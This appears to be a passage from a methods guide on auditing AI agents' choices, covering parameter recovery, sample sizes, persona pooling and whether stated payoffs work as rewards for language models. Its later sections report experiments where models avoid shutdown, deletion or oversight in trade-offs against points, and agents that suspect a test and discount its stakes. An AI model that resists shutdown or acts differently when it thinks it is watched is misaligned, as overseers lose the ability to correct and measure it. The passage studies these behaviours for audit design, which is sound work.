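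### Testing a design on simulated agents

Parameter recovery shows how a design will perform before anyone collects data. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, describe three steps:

1. Pick true parameter values and use the model to simulate choices from them.
2. Fit the same model to the simulated choices.
3. Repeat this for many simulated agents and correlate the fitted values with the true ones.

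The experimenter should check the average error and the scatter of the estimates as well as their correlation with the true values, because estimates that were always twice the true value would correlate with it perfectly. The simulated sample should be the same size as the planned one. If the results are poor, repeating the simulation with a very large sample shows whether there were too few choices or the design cannot identify the quantity being estimated.

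In recovery tests, simulated agents normally follow the fitted model exactly. To test the effect of lapses, Guo and colleagues replaced some simulated choices with random ones. Estimates of choice consistency worsened most, and replacing only 5% of choices could make a study less able to detect a difference between two conditions.

### When errors come in pairs

Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimates together can mislead. Suppose the agent with log odds of 3s − 1, where s is the stakes multiplier, makes 100 choices at each of two stakes levels. The table gives the standard error, or typical chance error, of each estimate.

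| Stakes used | Slope (true value 3) | Intercept (true value −1) | Correlation between the two errors | Switching point (true value 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.74 | 0.52 | −0.94 | 0.10 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.59 | 0.06 |

With stakes of 0.5 and 1, a sample that by chance gives a slope of 4 will typically give an intercept of about −1.65. An analyst who looks at the two numbers separately would report that the agent responds more to points and also likes the side task more, even though a single chance error produced both results. The switching point is less affected because the errors in the slope and intercept partly cancel in the ratio. If those errors were independent, the switching point's standard error would be 0.19 instead of 0.10.

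The problem is common in models that turn payoffs into values and then values into choice probabilities. In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020) found strong correlations between the parameters of these two steps in models of risky choice, categorisation and memory. In their simulations, these correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups. Changing the noise model helped, such as by assuming a constant error rate, but this is a good remedy only if the agent's mistakes fit the new model.

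In curved models, a change in noise can shift the average estimate of a preference. Broomell, Sloman and He (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies*, simulated people with a true exponent of 0.3 choosing between gambles. The average estimate was 0.30 when choice sensitivity was 1.0 but 0.59 when it was 0.2. An agent that had only become noisier would therefore appear much less risk-averse, even though the analyst had fitted the correct model.

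### What one choice can teach

Suppose an agent picks option A with probability p. The share of A in n choices has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A small change in the share changes the log odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the variance of the estimated log odds is

[1/(p(1 − p))]² × p(1 − p)/n = 1/(n × p(1 − p))

If an agent picks A with probability p, each choice adds p(1 − p), the choice's Fisher information, to the precision of the estimate. This quantity is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. When an agent picks A 98% of the time, the experimenter learns little from seeing it pick A again.

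If the reward gap is known, a 10% rise in the choice temperature τ shrinks the log odds by about 10%, which is a larger absolute change when the log odds are large. The information about log τ is therefore p(1 − p) times the square of the log odds.

| Share choosing A | Information about the log odds, per choice | Choices for a standard error of 0.2 in the log odds | Choices for a standard error of about 20% in τ, with a known reward gap |
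|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 0.250 | 100 | Impossible |
| 73.1% | 0.197 | 127 | 127 |
| 88.1% | 0.105 | 238 | 60 |
| 95.3% | 0.045 | 553 | 61 |
| 98.2% | 0.018 | 1,415 | 88 |

The best reference pair for measuring temperature is one on which the agent makes the same choice about 92% of the time.

An experimenter who wants to estimate both the slope and the intercept has to compromise on how widely to spread the choices. With half the choices at log odds of x and half at −x, the joint precision of the two estimates is proportional to x × p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability at x. Widening the spread raises x but lowers p(1 − p), and the product peaks at x = 1.543. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives the corresponding probabilities as 0.176 and 0.824. When fitting an ordinary straight line to measurements, by contrast, the best design uses the most extreme points available.

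For the agent with log odds of 3s − 1, the best stakes are 0.85 and −0.18, where the minus sign means that the side task offers slightly more. These stakes need about 96% as many choices as stakes of 0 and 1 to reach the same precision.

The best points depend on the curve the experimenter is trying to estimate. If the temperature doubles, they move to 1.36 and −0.70, and stakes of 0 and 1 are only 72% as efficient as the best design. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) examined six ways of expressing uncertainty about the curve beforehand. All six moved the upper of the two best points for a logistic curve but left the best points unchanged for the gamma model, another common type.

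The extra stakes levels needed to check for lapses and curvature also protect against a wrong guess. Another solution is to run the experiment in two stages. *A Model Guided Approach to Evoke Homogeneous Behavior During Temporal Reward and Loss Discounting* describes fitting a model to each person's first set of choices, then building a second set in which the model predicted that person would take the immediate option 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. These targets suit estimating preferences, but an experimenter interested in temperature should also include some choices where the model predicts a stronger preference for one option.

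### Sample sizes for the drifting agent

The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size. To tell a share of p₁ from a share of p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent choices. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. For the fall from 88.1% to 73.1% in the share of the assigned task, this gives about 105 choices per date. Small changes are much more expensive to detect. A 20% rise in temperature would lower the share only to 84.1%, and detecting that takes about 1,190 choices per date.

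Finding the cause of the fall requires choices at other stakes. The next table gives the number of choices per group needed to tell apart two agents that both started with log odds of 3s − 1 and then changed in different ways.

| Stakes | Temperature doubled or side task gained appeal | Temperature doubled or payoff weight fell by a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 1,010 |
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
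| 2 | 205 | 1,120 |
| 4 | About 2,000 | About 3,900 |

The first comparison takes five times as many choices at double stakes as at zero stakes. The shares are 92% and 98% at double stakes, and 38% and 12% at zero stakes.

These numbers apply when the experimenter observes an agent of each kind. An operator with one agent and exact predictions for both explanations would need only about 23 choices at zero stakes. In practice, the predictions come from the agent's earlier choices and have errors. Showing that the share at zero stakes has moved from its earlier 27% also takes more choices than deciding between the two explanations, about 105 per date if the side task gained appeal and 290 if the temperature doubled.

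Broomell and colleagues recommend varying the other parameters too when planning sample sizes, because a study's power can depend on them. If the agent had started with no unscaled preference and a payoff weight of 1, the number of choices needed at zero stakes would rise from 40 to 66. If the agents instead kept their original parameters but both lapsed on 10% of their choices, the number needed would rise only from 40 to about 54 at zero stakes, but from 205 to about 480 at double stakes.

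### More choices or better ones

Adding a type of choice that identifies a missing quantity does not guarantee a useful estimate of it. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Jeff Helzner simulated agents choosing between options with uncertain outcomes, then used a model to estimate their sensitivity, their beliefs about how likely each outcome was, and the utility of the outcomes between the worst and the best. The model recovered sensitivity well, and its 90% intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 runs. The choices provided little information about beliefs and utilities, because a change in one can nearly cancel the effect of a change in the other.

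In theory, gambles with stated probabilities solve this problem for utilities, since the agent's beliefs no longer matter. Helzner tested this in 100 simulations, comparing 50 uncertain choices with a mixture of 25 uncertain choices and 25 such gambles. The mixture narrowed the interval for utility by 0.8%, left the average error almost unchanged, and brought no detectable gain for sensitivity. Going from 25 uncertain choices to 50 cut the error in sensitivity by 27%, close to the 29% expected from doubling any sample.

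Helzner did not select the gambles to be informative about utility, so a better set might have helped more. Olschewski and colleagues show how much the selection can matter. They simulated people with exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 who made 60 choices between gambles, using three different sets:

| How the gambles were selected | Average error in the exponent | Estimates wrong by more than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
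| At random | 46% | 72% |
| At random, excluding gambles that are plainly worse and large gaps in average payoff | 21% | 42% |
| So that the preferred gamble switches at some exponent between 0.2 and 2.8 | 12% | 17% |

An error of more than 0.2 can make a risk-averse person look risk-seeking. The third set works best because each pair of gambles has a switching point within the plausible range, so every choice helps locate the exponent. In many pairs from the other sets, the same gamble is better whatever a person's attitude to risk.

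Estimating sensitivity takes more data than estimating the exponent. With 180 choices from the best set, the average error was about 5% for the exponent but 40% for sensitivity. Rescaling the values before applying the softmax rule, for instance by converting them back into money, reduced the error in sensitivity to 14%. Reducing it to 10% took 300 choices, and reducing it to 5% took about 900. An operator who wants to detect small changes in noise should expect to need samples of this size even with a good design.

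Different sets of choices can also produce different parameter estimates for the same person. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* fitted 11 models of how people trade off money against delay to three subsets of each person's choices. Only two of the 37 parameters were clearly correlated across all three pairs of subsets. An experimenter who changes the choice set between dates may therefore mistake the effect of the new set for a change in the agent.

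### Mixing agents with different preferences

Analysts often pool choices from several agents, prompts or personas (characters that a language model is told to play) to get a larger sample. Pooling can make the choices look noisy even when each chooser is consistent.

Suppose a language model answers half the probes as one persona and half as another. Both personas have a payoff weight of 1.5 and a temperature of 1. The first likes the assigned task and has log odds of 3s + 1, while the second prefers the side task and has log odds of 3s − 3. Their average is 3s − 1, the log odds used earlier. The table compares the personas' pooled choices with those of a single agent that had log odds of 3s − 1 before its temperature doubled.

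| Stakes | One agent, temperature doubled | Two personas pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 97.6% |

Up to the original stakes, the two columns are almost the same, although neither persona is noisier than the original agent. The pooled curve is flat because the personas switch at different payoffs. At s = 1/3, one picks the assigned task 88% of the time and the other 12%, averaging 50%. If an agent used one persona in March and a mixture of two in June, an analyst who pooled the choices would conclude that its temperature had doubled.

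High stakes help expose the mixture, because large payoffs outweigh both personas' preferences. A more direct solution is to record which persona or prompt produced each choice and give each its own intercept in the model. With enough choices from each, the analyst would find two steep curves instead of one flat one.

Pooling also distorts the results when agents have the same preferences but differ in sensitivity. Golman (2011) proves in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* that, with two options of unequal value, a single sensitivity fitted to such a group is always below the group's true average. For example, two agents with sensitivities of 1 and 3 per point have an average of 2, but the sensitivity fitted to their pooled choices is 1.67 when the payoff gap is one point. With a gap of four points, it falls to 1.18 because nearly all the mistakes come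 from the less sensitive agent.

Golman shows that this bias disappears as the payoff gap shrinks to zero. In a stakes experiment, the bias therefore flattens the pooled curve most at high stakes. An analyst could mistake this flattening for diminishing returns or for noise that grows with the payoffs.

### Many answers to one prompt

Researchers can easily ask a language model the same question a thousand times. The answers give a precise estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but they provide little evidence of how it would respond to other prompts, because any peculiarity in the wording affects every answer in the same way.

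Suppose the model chooses the assigned task 80% of the time on average, but the share varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With k prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the estimated average is

0.01/k + 0.15/(k × m)

The 0.01 is the variance between prompts, and the 0.15 is the average variance of a single answer within a prompt. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term. The table shows the effect for 1,000 answers in total.

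| Prompts | Answers to each | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 |

Treating all the answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points in every row. With five prompts, the 1,000 answers give only as much precision as about 74 answers to separate prompts. The sample sizes calculated above assume independent choices, so they apply to repeated answers to one prompt only if the operator's question is about that prompt.

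Distinct choices can be more informative than repeated ones, even when the aim is to measure consistency. Olschewski and colleagues compared 60 different pairs of gambles with 15 pairs shown four times each. The 60 different pairs estimated both the exponent and sensitivity at least as well, and their advantage was larger for sensitivity.

Repetition is still useful in a panel, where the same prompts appear on both dates. Fixed differences between prompts cancel out of the comparison, and repeated answers show precisely how much the agent's choices changed on each prompt. But the size of the change may vary from prompt to prompt. If the side task gains appeal only when the prompt mentions a deadline, an experimenter using five prompts without deadlines will miss the change, however many times each is repeated. An operator who wants to know about the agent's work in general should therefore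 use additional choices on new prompts once each existing prompt has enough answers for a usable estimate.

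## Whether stated payoffs matter to an AI agent

More choices make an estimate more precise, but they do not show that the payoffs stated in the prompt matter to the agent. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the agent's inputs and outputs, and can change only what the agent is told it will gain. The rescaling designs assume that these stated payoffs act as rewards, with a payoff weight w that stays the same when the numbers change. This assumption often fails in experiments with language models.

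### Reward, instruction or text

Stated payoffs could influence a language model in at least three ways. The model may value points, as the softmax formula assumes, so that a larger gap between payoffs has more influence. It may treat the payoffs as part of an instruction. Prompts that list points usually also ask the model to earn as many as possible, and the model only has to see which number is larger to obey. Or the numbers may change the reply through whatever the model learned to associate with them as text. For example, "0.02" and "2,000" tend to appear in different kinds of documents.

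The earlier agent, with log odds of 3s − 1, picks its assigned task 88% of the time when the two tasks earn 4 points and 2 points. In this example, the prompt also says that a point is worth one cent. The table shows how often the agent would pick the assigned task after three changes to the prompt.

| How the numbers act | 2 points and 1 point, worth 1 cent each | 2 points and 1 point, worth 2 cents each | No points for either task |
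|---|---|---|---|
| As reward | 62% | 88% | 27% |
| As an instruction to earn the most points | 88% | 88% | The instruction gives no answer |
| As text | May rise or fall | May rise or fall | May rise or fall |

The first change halves the stakes, and the second halves the numbers but keeps the stakes the same. Only the first should affect the agent's choices if the numbers act as reward, and neither should if they act as an instruction.

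A model may also respond to points only because the prompt sets them as the goal, and respond more strongly when the gap is larger. Its choices would then match the first row. The auditor can detect this by deleting the sentence that sets the goal, after which the model should stop responding to the payoffs.

### Rescaling the prisoner's dilemma

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested rescaling on five commercial models. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. At the original scale, a player received these penalties:

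| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 10 |
| Player defects | 0 | 6 |

Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. In each game, a model played ten rounds against a copy of itself. The researchers told each player the number of rounds and whether it was cooperative or selfish, and asked it to minimise its total penalty. They used prompts in five languages and ran 10,000 games, which produced 200,000 decisions. The table gives the percentage of decisions to cooperate at seven of the ten scales.

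| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 |

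Across all ten scales, the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates ranged from 8.1 percentage points for Claude to 63.6 for Grok. All five gaps were larger than chance would explain. Much of the change happened at or below the original scale. The models moved in different directions, so their average varied by only 15.4 points.

Best-response theory predicts that multiplying the penalties will not change how players act, because defecting still gives a lower penalty whatever the partner does. Since the players know which round is last, a player who cares only about its own penalty should defect in every round. But the models often cooperated, and their rate of cooperation depended on the scale of the penalties.

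Under a softmax rule with a fixed temperature, choices become more one-sided as the penalties grow. Defecting saves a player 2 to 4 points in the current round at the original scale, and 20 to 40 points when the penalties are ten times larger. Claude cooperated 45.2% of the time at the original scale, which is a log odds of −0.19. At ten times the scale, the rule predicts a log odds of about −1.9 and a cooperation rate of about 13%, but Claude cooperated 43.5% of the time.

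The softmax rule does not fit Grok's choices even with an added preference that doesn't scale with the stakes. If the model combines a fixed preference for defecting with a benefit from cooperating that grows with the penalties, a softmax curve that matches Grok's rates at scales of 0.01 and 1 predicts 40% cooperation at 0.25 and almost 100% at 100. The actual rates were 81.5% and 65.4%. In English, French and Vietnamese, Grok cooperated at least 98% of the time at scales of 10 and 1,000 but only 62% to 72% of the time at 100, a dip that no response growing steadily with the stakes can produce.

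The persona line in the prompt provides another test. Telling a player that it is cooperative should add a preference for cooperating that does not change with the stakes. In the softmax model, higher stakes can outweigh this preference but cannot reverse it. However, at a scale of 0.1, Claude cooperated 23 percentage points less often when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish, and at 0.25 it cooperated 21 points more often. Gemini's difference went from 58 points less at 0.1 to 12 points more at 0.25. At a scale of 0.1, no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1, which may matter if the models process fractions differently from larger numbers.

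Larger penalties also did not generally make play more regular. Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with four standard strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. From the smallest scale to the largest, the average number of moves that departed from the closest strategy rose from 0.27 to 1.14 for Qwen and from 0.48 to 1.36 for Gemini. It fell only for Grok. These departures may be part of a more complicated strategy, so they are not a direct measure of noise.

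Han and colleagues also simulated a population whose members copy more successful strategies through a softmax-like rule with a fixed sensitivity to payoffs. As the scale rose, the share of members who always defect grew from 27% to nearly 100%. The share of the language models' games that most resembled always defecting fell from 44% to 28%.

The cause of the scale effects is unknown. Han and colleagues suggest four possibilities, which could act together: the story and persona in the prompt do not grow with the payoffs, models represent unusual numbers differently, companies train their models differently, and models may have learned distorted associations between size and importance from human text. A small test with Gemini makes it less likely that the number of decimal places explains the effects. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation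 by about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by 9.6 points.

The prompts also don't specify whether a penalty of 60 is ten times as bad as a penalty of 6 or the same penalty in smaller units. The experiment therefore shows that the models' choices depend on the numbers, but not whether the models are responding to the stakes or to the notation. Every player also faced a copy of itself, so a change in one player's behaviour could change its partner's, as in the matching pennies experiments.

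### Trading points against pain or deletion

Another design, from research on whether AI systems could have feelings, keeps the points fixed and gradually makes the highest-scoring option worse in some other way. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models, which chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. The prompt told them to maximise points, but said that choosing 3 would also cause a momentary feeling of pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10.

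If the extra point from choosing 3 over 2 is worth w, and each unit of stated pain costs the model p, then at intensity k

log odds of 3 over 2 = (w − p × k) / τ

The switching point is k = w/p, which does not depend on the temperature. A model that only followed the instruction to maximise points would always choose 3 and have no switching point.

The nine models each chose option 3 in all 50 runs when the prompt did not mention pain or pleasure. When the prompt used numbered pain levels, six of the nine chose option 3 less often as the intensity rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ went from mostly choosing it to mostly avoiding it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity.

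The results changed when Keeling and colleagues described the pain in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ still switched clearly, and Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was excruciating. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs with "extremely intense" pain but only 8% with "excruciating" pain. If the models had been weighing the stated pain against points, its effect should not have weakened at the top of the scale, so the wording itself probably influenced some of these choices.

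Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with consequences that an AI system might care about: less computing hardware, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. They tested eight models on all six consequences, with 50 answers at each intensity from 0 to 10. Intensity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, but they judged only 5 of those 23 coherent.

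The figure of 5 probably understates how many models responded steadily to intensity. To count as coherent, a model's share of points-maximising choices had to change in the same direction, or stay level, at every step up the scale. With only 50 answers per level, chance variation often breaks this rule. An agent that followed the softmax rule exactly, with log odds that fell by 0.5 per level and reached zero at level 5, would show at least one reversal in more than two-thirds of experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always choosing 3 to never choosing it as its capability restrictions grew, but this counted as a weak response because the change was uneven.

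But a significant effect does not prove that the model was weighing the consequence. At intensity 0, the prompt contained the same words but the consequence could not happen. GPT-4o's fitted curve for shutdown implies that it chose 3 only about 10% of the time even then, so the mention of shutdown seems to have been enough to steer it away from 3. In the deletion version, Claude Opus 4.1 always chose 3 at intensity 0 and never at higher intensities, so it responded to whether deletion was possible, but the mildest threat had the same effect as the most severe.

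A model may also avoid shutdown because it expects to earn more points in later rounds. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models it was the final round. The resulting changes did not fit a strategy of maximizing points, but this test had only ten answers per intensity.

Neither study varied the number of points or moved the highest score away from option 3. If the options gave 10, 20 and 30 points, a model that valued points in proportion to their number would tolerate ten times as much pain before switching, while a model following an instruction to get the highest score would not change its behaviour. Moving the highest score to other options would reveal any preference for the digit 3.

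### Payoffs judged against their neighbours

Language models can also judge payoffs relative to the alternatives, as people do in the range-adaptation experiments. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested four models, including GPT-4, on five slot-machine tasks from studies of people. The prompt listed the earlier payoffs of machines that had always appeared in the same pairs or groups of three, and the models then had to choose between machines from different groups.

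Hayes and colleagues measured how often the models picked the machine that had usually beaten the others in its own group. In one task, the models did so on 72.1% of choices, compared with 62.5% for an agent maximising its payoffs. When the prompt also stated which machine had paid more in each round, the models' rate rose to 92.6%, although the payoffs already contained that information.

The added comparisons raised average accuracy across the five tasks from 74.6% to 81.5% within the original groups, but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% on the later choices. Changing the wording therefore changed which machines the models treated as valuable, even though the payoffs were the same.

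As with people, a model that judged payoffs entirely by comparison would not respond to rescaling, even if the payoffs mattered to it. The four models date from 2023 and early 2024, so these results may not apply to current ones. A similar experiment could skip the learning phase and state the payoffs directly, which would be closer to how an audit presents them.

### Preferences that do not improve the work

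Even if a model consistently chooses one outcome over another, the preferred outcome may not motivate it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities, and fitted a value to each outcome. The fitted values predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

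The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese text into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. Each model produced one version of the work for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three AI judges compared the two versions without knowing what the prompt had promised.

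| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Combinations of model and task with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to do well or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

In these tasks, telling the models to try harder improved their work, which shows that they could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Offering them outcomes they had ranked highly did not work, and the 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6% rules out an average effect anywhere near as large as that of urging.

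Stated consequences did affect the work in one case, when winning would fund something harmful. The models' work then won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that the models had probably learned to refuse during training, so the result may reflect a trained reluctance to help. *Value Leakage* (2026) offers a possible exception to their main finding, reporting that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it.

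How the outcomes were presented may explain part of the gap. The models saw two outcomes side by side in the preference questions but only one in the writing tasks. A model that judges outcomes only by comparison could rank them consistently and still not react to a single offer. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, in which case the promise would give them no incentive, however much they valued the outcome.

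Abels and colleagues found a similar gap between the preferences models showed in simple choice tasks and their behaviour in games. They gave Gemma, Muse and Qwen 15 tests of preferences, such as dividing money between two people. They designed five of the tests, and the other ten were established. Without a persona, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own. In the three games about shared resources, their choices implied almost no concern for the partner.

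A preference model fitted to the tests therefore predicted lower earnings than all three language models achieved in all three games, even in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. But preferences estimated from one game helped predict behaviour in another. For most combinations of language model and games, these predictions were at least as accurate as assuming that the language model perfectly pursued its persona's goals. An estimate may therefore carry over between similar tasks even if it does not from a questionnaire to a game.

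### What stated payoffs can still measure

The designs in the earlier sections need payoffs to have a stable, gradual influence on choices within the probe task, but not to motivate the agent everywhere. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested had consistent rankings, though these did not affect the models' work. The AI shopping agents studied by Buecheler and colleagues kept choosing a product with a sales message until its price rose high enough to offset the message.

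A switching point can therefore be useful even if the agent cares about points only because the prompt asks it to. It then measures how strongly the side task competes with that instruction. If the agent needs an extra two-thirds of a point to choose the assigned task in March and a full point in June, the side task has become more competitive, and the operator would want to know this. But the agent may have become more attracted to the side task or less willing to follow the instruction, and the result does not show how it would behave in work without points.

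Stated payoffs also have to influence choices gradually. If an agent always picks the option with more points, however small the gap, its choices are orderly but the experimenter has no slope to measure. A straight-line fit is also meaningless if the response changes direction as the numbers grow, as Grok's does, even if the agent's choices at each scale are stable.

Using a narrower range of numbers should help. Between scales of 1 and 10 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation varied by about 1 percentage point for Qwen and 3 for Claude, but by 8 to 10 for the other three models. Some of that variation may be a real response to higher stakes. Low stakes are the most informative for telling noise from a change in values, but scaling down small payoffs produces fractions. The auditor can avoid this by starting with 400 and 200 points instead of 4 and 2, so that quartering the stakes gives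 100 and 50 instead of 1 and 0.5.

### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor should test how an agent responds to stated payoffs before using those payoffs to separate noise from a change in reward. These tests are cheap and need no access to the model's internals. For each of their main models, Han and colleagues paid between $3.68 and $67 for 40,000 decisions.

**Change of units.** The auditor should state in the prompt what a point is worth, so that the numbers and the stakes can be changed separately. For example, 4 points at one cent each and 400 points at a hundredth of a cent each are the same offer. If the agent's choices differ between the two, it is responding to the notation. About 220 independent choices for each version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 88% to 78%. The auditor should then keep the numbers the same and change the value of a point. If the choices don't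 change, the agent may be comparing only the numbers and ignoring the stated value.

Another useful version, proposed by Han and colleagues, leaves out the numbers and describes each outcome only by its rank, such as "the best possible outcome". If an agent makes the same choices with ranks as with numbers, the order of the payoffs may be all that matters to it.

**Zero stakes.** The auditor should include a version in which both tasks earn nothing, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If one option has a stated consequence, such as shutdown, the prompt should still mention it but set its intensity to zero. An agent that avoids the option anyway, as GPT-4o mostly did, is responding to the wording.

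**Relabelling.** Swapping the names and positions of the options shows whether the agent prefers a particular label. The auditor can also rename the points "credits" or use an invented word to find out whether the name matters. A stronger test is to prompt the agent to earn as few points as possible. If it immediately starts choosing the lower payoff, its earlier choices came mainly from the instruction.

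Relabelling can also reveal that the agent has misunderstood the situation. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, Qwen cooperated 7.2% of the time when the prompt called Qwen cooperative and 79.8% of the time when the prompt called Qwen selfish. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, and Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen took "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators. Presenting the same game as two companies sharing a cost would test this. In the Arabic and Chinese versions, the prompt listed penalties but asked the player to maximise a reward, so an agent that followed the wording literally would have aimed for the wrong outcome.

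An agent's choice should have a consequence it can observe. The simplest way to arrange this is to make the agent do the task it picks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, did this with 20 language models and found stable preferences for certain kinds of tasks. The preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, so results from older models may understate how consistently current ones choose. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same method, presents each pair of tasks in both orders, and also lets the model opt out of the work.

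Requiring the agent to do the task it chooses gives the choice a real consequence, but does not show that the points matter. To test that, the auditor can vary the points offered for more work. Suppose the agent can sort 5 files for 2 points or 20 files for x points, and must then do the sorting. If it chooses the smaller job when x is low and the larger job when x is high, the points influence its choice, and the auditor can compare that influence with the effect of real work. If it chooses the same job at every x, the points may have no effect, or its preference for that job may be too strong for the points on offer to change.

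The auditor could also replace points with something the agent can use, such as extra searches later in the session. This gives the payoff a real value, but the agent may use the searches for the assigned task, the side task or both. Their value would depend on what comes next, like that of the computing time in the earlier example of an agent that plans ahead.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent that suspects a test may decide that the stated payoffs are not real and ignore them. Suppose the agent with log odds of 3s − 1 ignores them on 10% of its choices, and in those cases picks the assigned task 27% of the time, as it would with nothing at stake. At double stakes, it would choose the assigned task 92% of the time instead of 99%, almost the same as if its temperature had doubled. At higher stakes, the share would level off at about 93%, as it does with lapses.

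Suspicion could also depend on the stakes. A promise of a million points may look more artificial than a promise of four, so the agent may take large payoffs less seriously. Its response to payoffs would then flatten at high stakes even without diminishing returns. It is an open question whether language models that suspect a test respond differently to stakes.

*Trilemma* (2026), which studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, describes a way to label suspicion that an auditor could use here. An AI judge reads each agent's reasoning and marks whether the agent treats the situation as made up, for instance by mentioning a grader or asking whether the people are real. A second judge records what the suspicion is about. The auditor could then compare choices made with and without suspicion at each level of stakes. If large payoffs cause more suspicion,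 pooling the levels would be misleading because the suspicious group would contain more high-stakes choices. The labels miss any suspicion that the agent does not write down.

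## Decoding temperature and access to output probabilities

Some language model interfaces let an auditor set the decoding temperature T, which is one source of noise, or read the model's output probabilities instead of estimating them from repeated choices. The auditor can test the audit itself by setting T, and can avoid much of the sampling by reading the probabilities. Neither method separates the payoff weight from the choice temperature.

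### From logits to a sampled token

The software that runs a language model divides the logits by T and applies the softmax rule to the whole vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000 tokens:

P(token i) = exp(logit of i / T) / [sum over all tokens j of exp(logit of j / T)]

It draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At T = 0, it takes the token with the highest logit.

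If the whole answer is a single token, A or B, then

log odds of A over B = (logit of A − logit of B) / T

The logits do not depend on the decoding temperature T, so doubling T halves the log odds between any two options. A model whose logit for A is 2 higher than for B picks A over B 98% of the time at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2.

This relation can fail in practice because many systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A common setting, top-p at 0.95, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. In the example, B would then never appear at T = 0.5. The relation can also fail when several tokens stand for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space before it. If A has two such tokens and B has one, all with equal logits, the model answers A two-thirds of the time at any T.

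High temperatures also produce more unusable replies. Suppose A has a logit of 20, B has 18 and 100,000 other tokens each have 0. The other tokens take 0.02% of the probability at T = 1 but 77% at T = 2. The log odds between A and B still halve, as long as the auditor drops the unusable replies.

### Logits as utilities

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* connects logits to the softmax model of choice by writing

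logit of A = κ × V(A) + ζ

Here V(A) is the value of option A, κ is a positive scale that converts value into logits, and ζ is a shift that may differ between prompts but is the same for every token. The shift cancels when one option is compared with another, which leaves

log odds of A over B = κ × (V(A) − V(B)) / T

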